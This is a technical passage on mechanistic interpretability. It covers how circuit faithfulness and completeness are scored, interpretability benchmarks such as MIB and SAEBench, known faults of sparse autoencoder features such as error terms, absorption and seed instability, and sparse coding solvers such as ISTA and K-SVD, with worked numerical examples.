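For a whole task, the two standard scores are faithfulness and completeness. Let $m$ again measure the model's preference for the right answer, averaged over prompts. $M$ is the full model, $C$ the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, $\bar C$ the model with only the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ the model with every node ablated. Arora and colleagues give the formulas as

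$$\mathrm{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \mathrm{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.3 and its complement alone 0.85. Faithfulness is $(3.3-0.5)/(4.0-0.5) = 0.8$, and completeness is $(0.85-0.5)/(4.0-0.5) = 0.1$. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If the complement had scored 2.6, completeness would be 0.6, and the circuit would have missed a second route to the answer, whatever its faithfulness.

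Averaging over prompts can hide errors. If the full model scores 4.0 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 6.0 and 2.0, average faithfulness is exactly 1, although the circuit doesn't match the model's score on either prompt.

Faithfulness also depends on the ablation baseline. An analyst can set ablated nodes to zero, to their mean, or to their values on a counterfactual prompt with a different answer. Zeros may push the model into states it never normally reaches. Counterfactual values push it towards the other answer, so the fully ablated model might score −4.0 instead of 0.5. Even if the circuit alone still scored 3.3, its faithfulness would rise from 0.8 to 0.91.

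*Circuit Tracing* scores attribution graphs for single prompts directly from their edges, which takes less compute than the measures above. The replacement score is the share of influence on the logits that starts at the input tokens. The rest starts at error nodes, which have no inputs. The completeness score, which has little to do with the completeness above, is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. Higher completeness scores are better.

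In the earlier example with a token $e$, features $p$ and $q$ and a logit $y$, suppose that 40 per cent of the input to $p$ now comes from an error node. The influence of $p$ is 0.875, so the error node accounts for $0.4 \times 0.875 = 0.35$ of the output, and the replacement score is 0.65. The influences of $y$, $p$ and $q$ add up to 2.125, so the completeness score is $1 - 0.35/2.125$, or about 0.84. The replacement score is lower because any path traced back from the output counts as unexplained once it reaches the error node. In *Circuit Tracing*, two graphs for the same prompt had nearly equal completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

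Graph size belongs beside these scores, because pruning trades one for the other. When pruned nodes count as errors, shrinking the graph for one acronym prompt from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. Comparing sizes across different kinds of node is harder. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use a weighted edge count,

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C}\frac{|N_u\cap N_C|}{|N_u|},$$

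where $N_u$ is the set of dimensions in component $u$ and $N_C$ the set of dimensions in the circuit. If a circuit keeps 96 of a component's 768 dimensions and all 40 of its outgoing edges, those edges count as five. Applied to learned features, the same rule would make wide dictionaries look cheap, since each feature would be a smaller fraction of the whole.

None of these scores shows whether an individual edge is right, so an experimenter has to check by changing a node and comparing the effect with the graph's prediction.

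### How good scores can mislead

Reconstruction error weights each direction by its variance, but a later layer may depend on a direction with little variance. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, and the next layer reads only the second. A dictionary that reconstructs the first perfectly and replaces the second with its mean leaves only 1% of the variance unexplained (an FVU of 0.01), but its features contain no information that the next layer uses. Something similar probably happened when Marks and colleagues removed small residual-stream errors and destroyed the model's performance.

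When a dictionary replaces a computation, as a transcoder does, even an FVU of zero wouldn't prove that it works the way the model does. *Circuit Tracing* notes that it might match the model on all its training data by a different mechanism and then go wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

A readable graph can also mislead, because a feature's label can be broader than the feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. A graph with a node labelled "say 'during'" would be easy to read on any one prompt, but it would suggest a general mechanism that the dictionary does not contain. *Circuit Tracing* also groups related features in its diagrams, leaves out those that seem uninteresting, and gives no sufficiency score for these simplified versions. Its interventions usually change several features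 at once, at whichever layer gives the largest effect, so they can confirm the outline of an explanation but are a poor test of its details.

### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so most dictionary scores have no reference point. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built one for indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier research had traced the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to answer "Mary". These heads depend on three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the repeated subject (John), and which name comes first.

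A supervised dictionary has one vector for every value of every attribute. The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the mean activation over prompts where this is true, minus the mean over all prompts:

$$u_{\mathrm{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \mathrm{IO}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

Adding the three relevant vectors to the overall mean reconstructs an activation. Makelov and colleagues then put supervised dictionaries and SAEs through three tests:

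- For sufficiency, they replaced the activations with reconstructions and checked how much of the preference for the right name survived. For necessity, they removed the reconstruction, kept only the mean and the error, and checked that performance fell as far as it does with the mean alone.
- For control, they edited one attribute, for example by subtracting the "Mary" vector and adding another name's. The edit succeeded if the model's prediction matched the one it makes with the real activations from a prompt containing that name. For SAEs, a greedy search chose which few features to remove or add, so nobody had to label the features first.
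- For interpretability, they compared the prompts that activate each feature with sets defined by the attributes, and scored the match by F1, which combines precision and recall: $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.

The control test also needs a limit on the size of the edit. An SAE could have a separate feature for every combination of two names and their order. Swapping one feature would then change any attribute, but only by overwriting the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore measure what share of the reconstruction each edit removes.

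Standard ReLU SAEs trained on the task's own prompts did well on sufficiency and necessity but clearly worse than the supervised dictionaries on control. SAEs trained on general web text did worse on both. In an earlier version of the work, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found that they often had to change 32 or more features in these general SAEs to get a noticeable effect, and that these SAEs controlled the model no better than task-trained SAEs whose write vectors stayed random. In the later version, which added newer SAE types, TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionaries with only two features changed. So did gated SAEs, to a lesser degree, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. The poor results in the earlier version were therefore partly due to the type of SAE.

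The test can rank dictionaries at the same place in the model, but only on a task whose relevant attributes are already known, which rules out open-ended text. It does not score edges. The encouraging results come from SAEs trained on the task's own prompts, while circuit graphs normally use dictionaries trained on general text.

### The shared benchmarks

Much of the evidence on feature circuits comes from the subject-verb agreement task of Marks and colleagues. It has four sentence types: a bare subject, a subject followed by a prepositional phrase, and two with relative clauses, one testing the verb inside the clause and the other the verb after it. Arora and colleagues select circuits on 300 pairs of prompts per type and test them on 40 more, with mean ablation. A few hundred nodes can now reach nearly perfect scores, so the task distinguishes methods mainly by how small their circuits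 are.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) covers more ground: indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Its circuit track measures faithfulness $f$ at ten circuit sizes, where $k$ is the share of the model's edges that the circuit keeps, and summarises the curve in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

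The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out parts of the model that work against the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) counts any departure from the full model as an error. The earlier comparison of RelP with attribution patching used CMD.

MIB is better suited to comparing attribution methods than dictionaries, because the circuits in its main results are made of attention heads and whole MLPs. The CMD integral also gives little weight to small circuits. If a method's circuits recovered nothing up to 5 per cent of the edges and everything from 10 per cent upwards, its CMD would be only about 0.07. Feature circuits often keep far less than 5 per cent of the available nodes.

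A separate track tests features directly. An experimenter runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the values of the features thought to represent the carried 1 with their values from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If those features represent the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better in this track than the plain dimensions of the activation vector. The best method learned its features with supervision. On the easier science questions in Gemma 2, interventions on the answer succeeded 82 per cent of the time with selected plain dimensions and 70 per cent with selected SAE features, averaged over layers.

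Few teams have entered so far, though the leaderboard remains open. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports three teams in the circuit track and one in the feature track. The best CMD scores on indirect object identification were already between 0.01 and 0.03 in all four models, which leaves little room for improvement. The best score on the harder science questions was 0.18.

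SAEBench scores dictionaries at a single place in a model, without building a graph. Karvonen and colleagues ran its eight evaluations on more than 200 SAEs of seven types, and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on other evaluations. Two of the evaluations adapt the biography experiment of Marks and colleagues. Spurious correlation removal measures how much switching off a few features reduces a classifier's bias. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the features for one class degrades only that class's classifier.

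A recent audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), casts doubt on both. Chanin saved SAEs at many points during training and found that, with 500 features switched off, both scores fell as training went on. Taken at face value, these results would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also scored one SAE five times with different random seeds to find how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be meaningful. The threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 features, it was 0.083, while the score itself was only 0.094.

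Retraining adds more noise. Chanin trained four close variants of one SAE type from three seeds each, and only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants better than chance. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the other three was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, but even this separated such similar SAEs poorly. SAEBench can therefore support claims about large differences between dictionaries, but a narrow win from a single training run is almost no evidence that one dictionary is better.

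### Conditions for a fair comparison

Two kinds of node are comparable only if little else differs between the experiments. Six conditions matter most:

- The model and the place in it should be the same. Arora and colleagues found that moving from an MLP's output to its hidden neurons made circuits about a hundred times smaller, with no learned dictionary involved.
- Dictionaries should have matched L0, and graphs matched node counts. One matched point can mislead, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200.
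- Both graphs should use the same attribution method, or a better estimate of influence may pass for a better set of nodes.
- The ablation baseline should be the same. Mueller and colleagues tested circuits with counterfactual ablations, and circuits selected with counterfactual ablations duly beat those selected with mean ablations.
- Error nodes need the same treatment. Arora and colleagues let an SAE's error term join the circuit if its score is high enough. Reporting results with and without error nodes shows how much of the score they supply.
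- The cost of training should be stated, along with the number of training runs. Neurons come free with the model. A cross-layer transcoder is expensive to train, though the cost is spread over every graph that anyone later draws with it.

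## Why look beyond sparse autoencoder features?

SAE features make circuits easier to read, but they introduce several faults into the graph. An SAE leaves part of every activation unexplained. Its features don't activate on some inputs that fit their labels, and many of them differ from one training run to the next. It is also trained to reconstruct activations without regard to how later layers use them. SAE researchers have proposed a remedy for each fault, but most are partial because several of the faults don't come from the autoencoder itself.

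### Error nodes carry real computation

Marks and colleagues found that the model depended on the SAE errors in the residual stream. Removing the errors for the MLP and attention outputs did less harm, and Jafari and colleagues saw the same pattern in *RelP*. The errors can also be large. On the task prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), public Gemma Scope SAEs with roughly 100 active features left 6 per cent of the variance unexplained at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B and 53 per cent at layer 22.

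*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a preliminary project report, examines what these errors do in the same model. Using agreement sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the team replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages in all but the final two layers, and the model kept only 13 per cent of its performance. When they then reset about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values, performance recovered to between 75 and 90 per cent. Much of what the errors carry therefore ends up, a few layers later, in features that the SAEs do capture. In a graph, these features would appear but would trace back to opaque nodes. The team's leading guess is that the model builds such features over several layers, and that an SAE at any one layer misses the unfinished versions.

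A wider SAE removes only some of the error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted the best linear map from the activation to the SAE's error. They call the part that this map predicts linear error, and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew wider at the same L0. For example, if a wider SAE reduced the unexplained variance from 20 to 16 per cent of the total, linear error might fall from 8 to 4 per cent while nonlinear error stayed at 12 per cent.

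The linear part of the SAE error probably contains more of the features that a wider SAE would learn than the nonlinear part does. Both parts raise the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size. Little of the error in these SAEs comes from the amortisation gap, which is the extra error from using an encoder instead of searching for good features for each activation. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with such a search, keeping the same dictionary and the same number of features per activation, total unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 per cent and nonlinear error hardly changed.

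Errors also compound when an analyst inserts SAEs at many layers. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted five SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B without error terms, and the cross-entropy loss reached almost 10 nats. Predicting tokens from their overall frequency alone would give a lower loss. They then kept the SAEs fixed and trained small additions to the model's weights to make its outputs with the SAEs inserted match the original outputs. With seven SAEs, at a different set of layers, this lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. But a circuit graph built this way describes the adapted model, which may not compute its answer in the same way as the original.

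### Features that stay silent where they should fire

When a general concept and a specific one occur together, an SAE can save activity by merging them. Chanin and five co-authors named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a unit vector $s$ and "snake" along a perpendicular unit vector $n$. Its activation is $s$ on "sugar" and $s+n$ on "snake". A reader would hope for one feature per direction, with both active on "snake". But this SAE reconstructs both words perfectly too:

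| Feature | Read vector | Write vector | Activation on "sugar" | Activation on "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $s-n$ | $s$ | 1 | 0 |
| "Snake" | $\sqrt2\,n$ | $(s+n)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | $\sqrt2$ |

On "snake" it needs one active feature instead of two, and the activations sum to 1.41 instead of 2, so its sparsity penalty is lower.

Suppose a prompt asks for a word's first letter, and the logit for "S" has the read vector $s$. For "sugar", the graph has an edge of weight 1 from the "starts with S" feature to the logit. For "snake", this edge is missing, and the "snake" feature has an edge of weight $\sqrt2\,s^\top(s+n)/\sqrt2 = 1$ instead. The total influence is correct, but a reader may conclude that the model applies a general rule to "sugar" and has memorised the spelling of "snake". Switching off the "starts with S" feature would seem to confirm this, because it would not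 change the "S" logit for "snake".

Chanin and colleagues found that the main feature for words starting with S did not activate on "short". Their ablations showed that a feature for the word "short" supplied the first-letter information instead.

To count such cases, researchers train a linear probe to recognise the letter from the activation. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a token counts as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, none of the letter's main features fires, and another active feature supplies at least 40 per cent of the activation's component along the probe's direction. By this measure, absorption increased as SAEs became sparser and their dictionaries larger. The main features can also fail to fire without absorption. In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, they fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of a letter's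 tokens, and no other feature absorbed the rest.

*How Do SAE Circuits Fail?* examines the consequences for a circuit in a small Gemma model, using words that start with E. Over 5,000 prompts, two features had by far the largest average effect on the answer, so a small circuit would probably keep only those two. But in about 20 per cent of the prompts, another feature had the largest effect. Absorption may not be the reason, because an absorbing feature should write partly in the same direction as the features it replaces. Only 6 per cent of these substitutes had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either of the two main features, compared with nearly a quarter of all features.

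A wider dictionary can also split one feature into several narrower ones. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which would make a graph clearer. But a feature can split into detectors for particular words. One step in the model's computation then becomes many nodes with weak edges, and pruning may remove some of them.

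One response is the Matryoshka SAE, which sums reconstruction errors at several levels of sparsity to encourage general features alongside specific ones. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) traces absorption to the hierarchy of concepts. When a concept such as "dog" includes several breeds, training can settle on one feature for border collies and another for all other breeds. The analysis covers transcoders as well as SAEs.

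The usual sparsity penalty also treats every position separately. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out that shuffling the patches of an image leaves an SAE's training loss unchanged. Nothing in the loss therefore encourages the SAE to describe neighbouring patches of one object with the same feature, and a feature for grass may fail to activate on some patches in the middle of a lawn. They added a loss term that encourages neighbouring patches to activate the same features, with separate features for local detail. On synthetic data with known concepts, this improved recovery of the concepts in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, a vision transformer, the F1 score of the best TopK SAE feature for each object class rose from 57.5 to 65.4 per cent of a linear probe's. Reconstruction got worse, mainly in fine detail. Neighbouring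 words depend on each other too, but these experiments covered only images.

### Another run gives another dictionary

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random seed. The SAEs shared just 30 per cent of their features. TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. A node in one circuit graph may therefore have no counterpart in a graph built from an equally good SAE.

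Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction, although they are a minority. The unstable 70 per cent respond mostly to rare surface patterns in the text, and each has little effect by itself. But they also reflect structure that recurs between runs. If a model represents something in a plane instead of along a line, two SAEs might cover the same plane with different features, one using the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the other $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$. An analyst could merge such features into one node, which would make the graph more reproducible but the node harder to label.

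Another option is to combine several SAEs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, either pooled SAEs trained from different seeds or trained each new SAE on the errors left by the previous ones. The ensembles had better reconstruction and stability than a single SAE with the same total number of features. The drawback of pooling for a graph is that the stable features appear several times, and their edges are divided among the copies.

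Tang and colleagues show that some dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, with zero loss, yet match none of the true features. Training can also get stuck before the loss reaches zero. For example, suppose an SAE with two features is trained on two concepts, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The first feature has an activation of 1 on both concepts and writes $(0.5,0.5)$, and the second never fires. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't help, because 1 is already the best activation for that write vector, and $(0.5,0.5)$ is the best write vector for those activations. The second feature receives no gradient, so the SAE keeps one feature for two unrelated concepts.

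These proofs rely on an approximation for very sparse data, with at most one active concept per input on average, and language model data is far less sparse. Tang and colleagues also propose a remedy called feature anchoring, which ties some features to directions already known to be meaningful. On a synthetic benchmark with 1,000 known features, anchoring increased a TopK SAE's recovery of the unanchored features from 84.9 to 87.6 per cent. A transcoder improved only from 23.6 to 25.1 per cent, so switching to another learned dictionary does not by itself solve the problem.

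### What an activation contains and how the model uses it

SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations sparsely, without regard to how the next layer uses them. To address this, Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). These are trained to keep the model's final output unchanged when the reconstruction replaces the activation, which favours features that affect the output. However, they are slow to train. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B, an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours to reach a loss that an ordinary SAE with an adapted model reached in 12. The route from one feature to the next also remains hard to trace, because it still passes through the many neurons of an MLP.

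David Udell and collaborators tried to follow such routes in GPT-2 small. They replicated the method of Marks and colleagues when it was new, and Udell reported the negative result on the forum LessWrong after *Circuit Tracing* had appeared. They multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of the loss and kept the features with the largest scores in every sublayer. An edge measured how much of a feature's effect passed through a particular later feature, after they had subtracted any indirect routes between the two. As a check, the method recovered a chain of features for words beginning with C, which the team had already found by other means. They then looked at the most influential feature for each of five prompts:

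| Prompt | Model's top next token | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan", 81% | Various surnames of people called Michael |
| "Make America Great" | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question", 6% | "question" |
| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello", 9% | Computer code |

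Udell judged that only the parenthesis and "question" features predicted the right token, and that the nodes before them explained little. Of the three strongest inputs to the parenthesis feature, two had no clear meaning and one responded to casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear features were also among the strongest inputs to the "question" feature. Udell argues that if the final node does not explain the answer, no earlier node can.

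Udell tested five prompts in one small model, which is weak evidence. The test was also harder than the original, in which Marks and colleagues compared paired prompts and so removed features equally active on both. Udell scored single prompts, where generic features can rank highly. Udell concludes that working circuits probably need features that span several layers, but did not test any such features.

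### Whether the effects of features add up

Readers of a graph tend to assume that the joint effect of several nodes is the sum of their separate effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested this assumption on SAE features in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one position, removed different subsets of them, and measured the model's response. They then fitted a formula that gives each feature one fixed effect and adds up the effects of the features still present.

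The formula left some variance unexplained in all 57 settings, but often very little. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the median was 2 per cent, compared with 12 per cent when randomly rotated vectors were used to describe the same activity. SAE features did better than the rotated vectors in all 18 comparisons. Adding terms for pairs of features also improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. SAE features therefore combine fairly predictably at a single position in one layer. This test did not cover removing nodes at many layers at once, as circuit experiments do.

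### Which faults another kind of node could remove

A better encoder would not prevent absorption. With the dictionary in the "snake" example, even a perfect solver would use only the "snake" feature to represent the activation $s+n$, because no other feature is needed. The interactions that Ma and colleagues measured arise in the layers after the SAE, so they would affect other kinds of nodes too.

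| Fault | Main source | Consequence for other nodes |
|---|---|---|
| A small part of the reconstruction error | The SAE's encoder | Solving for each code directly can remove it |
| Absorption, fragmentation and abrupt changes in the active set | The way training or the activation function enforces sparsity | Other sparse dictionaries, including transcoders, are also at risk |
| Most of the reconstruction error, and dependence on the seed | Learning a limited dictionary from data | Neurons avoid both because they are part of the model |
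| Little information about how the next layer uses a feature | The SAE's training target | Transcoders have a different target, the MLP's output |
| Effects that do not add up | Nonlinearities in the model itself | Nodes can reduce the interactions but not abolish them |

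## What changes when features are recovered by solving a linear inverse problem?

An analyst can discard an SAE's encoder, keep only the dictionary $D$, and search separately for a sparse code $z$ with $h \approx Dz$ for each activation vector $h$. This is a linear inverse problem. Computing $h$ from $z$ takes one matrix product, but recovering $z$ from $h$ is harder. The dictionary has more columns than $h$ has dimensions, so infinitely many codes would reproduce $h$, and the analyst uses sparsity to choose among them.

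Researchers used this approach on word vectors years before anyone trained an SAE on a large language model. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2015 experiment in which people picked out the word that did not belong in a group. They succeeded 57 per cent of the time when the groups came from raw word vectors, and 71 per cent when the groups came from sparse codes. By 2021, others had applied sparse coding to BERT, an early transformer.

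### When only one sparse code fits

Suppose a dictionary has columns $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation is $h = d_1 + 0.5\,d_2 = (1.3, 0.4)$. The true code is $(1, 0.5)$, and no other code fits because there are only two columns in two dimensions. If the dictionary has a third column, $d_3 = (-0.8, -0.6)$, then $h$ also equals $0.77\,d_1 - 0.67\,d_3$. Both codes use two features, so sparsity alone does not distinguish them. If activations must be nonnegative, as in a ReLU SAE, only the first code is allowed.

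Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries, gives conditions under which the answer is unique. The simplest uses the coherence of the dictionary, which is the largest overlap between two of its unit-length columns:

$$\mu(D) = \max_{i\neq j} |d_i^{\top} d_j|, \qquad k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu(D)}\right).$$

If a code with $k$ active features reproduces $h$ exactly and $k$ satisfies this inequality, no other code that reproduces $h$ is as sparse, and standard algorithms will find it. With all three columns of the example, $\mu$ is 0.96, so the guarantee applies only when one feature is active.

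*DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses this condition to judge dictionaries learned from language models. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a dictionary with 16,384 columns must have a coherence of at least about 0.019, a lower limit known as the Welch bound. At that coherence, the condition guarantees recovery of at most 26 active features. Learned dictionaries have much higher coherence, so the guarantee covers fewer.

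Coherence is a blunt measure because one bad pair of columns spoils it. The restricted isometry property looks at whole groups of columns instead. It requires that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert_2^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert_2^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert_2^2$$

for some $\delta$ below 1 and every $z$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. Two different codes with $k$ active features each differ in at most $2k$ entries, so $D$ cannot send them to the same activation. Random dictionaries with $m$ columns very probably meet this condition once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times $k\log(m/k)$.

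*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a million concepts, with 100 active and the constant set to 1, need about 920 dimensions. In the paper's simulations the constant was closer to 2, which raises the requirement to about 1,840 dimensions, still easily within a model width of 4,096. A purely linear readout would need roughly 20,000. These figures are encouraging but rough, because a trained model's feature directions are not random and nobody can feasibly check the property for a large dictionary.

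All these conditions assume that $D$ is known. Learning $D$ from activations is harder and also requires enough variety in the data. If feature 2 were always active at half the strength of feature 1, every activation would lie along $d_1 + 0.5\,d_2$, and no method could separate the two. Valentin and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of samples that grows with the square of the number of columns in $D$.

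### How the solvers work

The Lasso replaces the count of active features with the same penalty that many SAEs use in training:

$$\min_z\; \tfrac12\lVert h - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts from $z = 0$ and repeats two operations. It moves the code a small step $\eta$ in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, and then shrinks every entry towards zero:

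$$u = z + \eta\, D^{\top}(h - Dz), \qquad z_i \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(u_i)\,\max(|u_i| - \eta\lambda,\, 0).$$

FISTA is a faster version of ISTA that adds momentum. The first ISTA step takes the dot product of $h$ with every column of $D$ and applies a threshold. If it keeps only positive values, this step is the same as a ReLU encoder whose read vectors are the columns of $D$. Later steps correct the errors in this first estimate that arise because the columns overlap. The operation counts in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) imply that one iteration of such a solver takes about as much compute as a full pass through an SAE, so 100 iterations take about 100 times as much.

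Matching pursuit builds the code one feature at a time. It finds the column with the largest dot product with $h$, records that dot product as the feature's activation, subtracts the feature's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. In the two-column example, the dot products are 1.3 and 1.1, so it picks $d_1$ with an activation of 1.3. This leaves $(0, 0.4)$, whose dot product with $d_2$ is 0.32. After two steps the code is $(1.3, 0.32)$. The first activation is too high because it includes some of what $d_2$ contributed. If the algorithm can reselect features, further steps bring the code closer to $(1, 0.5)$.

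Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects this by using least squares to refit the activations of all chosen features together after each choice. Here it reaches $(1, 0.5)$ in two steps. Because the exact refit is awkward on graphics processors, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind used gradient pursuit in a 2024 research update. Gradient pursuit replaces the refit with a single gradient step on the chosen activations.

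| Method | Main cost for each vector | Code in the two-column example |
|---|---|---|
| Dot products with the columns | $dm$ multiplications | (1.3, 1.1) |
| ISTA with $\lambda = 0.1$, run to convergence | $2dm$ multiplications per iteration | (0.94, 0.44) |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | $dm$ once, then about $m$ per step if $D^{\top}D$ is already stored | (1.3, 0.32) |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, two steps | The same, plus a small least-squares fit at each step | (1, 0.5) |

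K-SVD uses a solver of this kind to learn the dictionary as well. It alternates between coding the data and improving the columns:

1. Code every activation vector with the current dictionary.
2. For one column, collect the vectors whose codes use it, and subtract what all the other columns contribute to them.
3. Find the single direction that best fits these remainders, which is their first singular vector. Make it the new column and update the activations to match.
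4. Do the same for every other column, then return to the first step.

The original K-SVD algorithm updates columns one at a time, and one round of updates takes on the order of $d^2kn$ operations for $n$ vectors with $k$ active features each. Valentin and colleagues update many columns in parallel and use a different batch of data in each round. Their version finished in about 8 minutes on 2.6 million activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 columns and 20 active features. They estimate that the original algorithm would have taken over 30 days.

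### What a single pass cannot correct

A trained encoder can avoid the error of the raw dot products. With the read vectors $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$, it would return exactly $(1, 0.5)$ in the example, and it would also be right for any other mixture of $d_1$ and $d_2$. Fixed overlap between two features therefore does not prevent an encoder from recovering them correctly.

The right correction depends on which features are active. Suppose feature 1 is active at 1 and feature 3 at 0.5, so that $h = (0.6, -0.3)$. The read vector $(1, -0.75)$ now gives 0.825 for feature 1. The vector $(1, -1.33)$ would give the correct value of 1, but it would be wrong whenever feature 2 is active instead. To be correct in both cases, a read vector would have to be perpendicular to both $d_2$ and $d_3$, but in two dimensions only the zero vector is. A solver restricted to nonnegative codes avoids this error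 because the three columns are spread around the plane so that every activation lies between exactly two of them.

O'Neill and colleagues prove that if there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together, an encoder with one linear map and one ReLU cannot recover every sparse code, even where compressed sensing shows that recovery is possible. Such an encoder therefore always has a nonzero amortisation gap.

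The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible code, so it does not show that the gap is large. An encoder may still do well on the codes that occur in practice. Earlier results that O'Neill and colleagues discuss show that an encoder finds the right active features with high probability if it starts close to the true dictionary and the codes are random. The theorem also does not cover encoders with more layers.

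O'Neill and colleagues estimated the size of the gap by simulating 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They gave each method the true dictionary and scored the method by the average correlation between the true and recovered activations. An encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the standard encoder, and optimising the SAE's code separately for each input scored highest.

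### Wrong codes or wrong dictionaries

Those simulations used the correct dictionary. If the dictionary is wrong, a better solver may only fit the wrong features more exactly. Suppose training had produced $(0, 1)$ as the second column instead of $(0.6, 0.8)$. Orthogonal matching pursuit would then return $(1.3, 0.4)$, which gives a perfect reconstruction even though both activations are wrong.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish these two kinds of error. They generated activations from known sparse features and kept certain combinations out of the training data. For example, features 1 and 2 might occur together in training, as might 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 would occur together only in the test data. A classifier then predicted from the recovered code whether feature 1 was above 0.5. In training, it could do well by relying on feature 2.

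FISTA with the true dictionary reached about 97 per cent accuracy on the new combinations, whether there were 50 features or 10,000, so the problem was solvable. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead kept a trained SAE's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with FISTA, the codes hardly improved. Many of the dictionary's columns pointed in substantially wrong directions, which no solver could correct.

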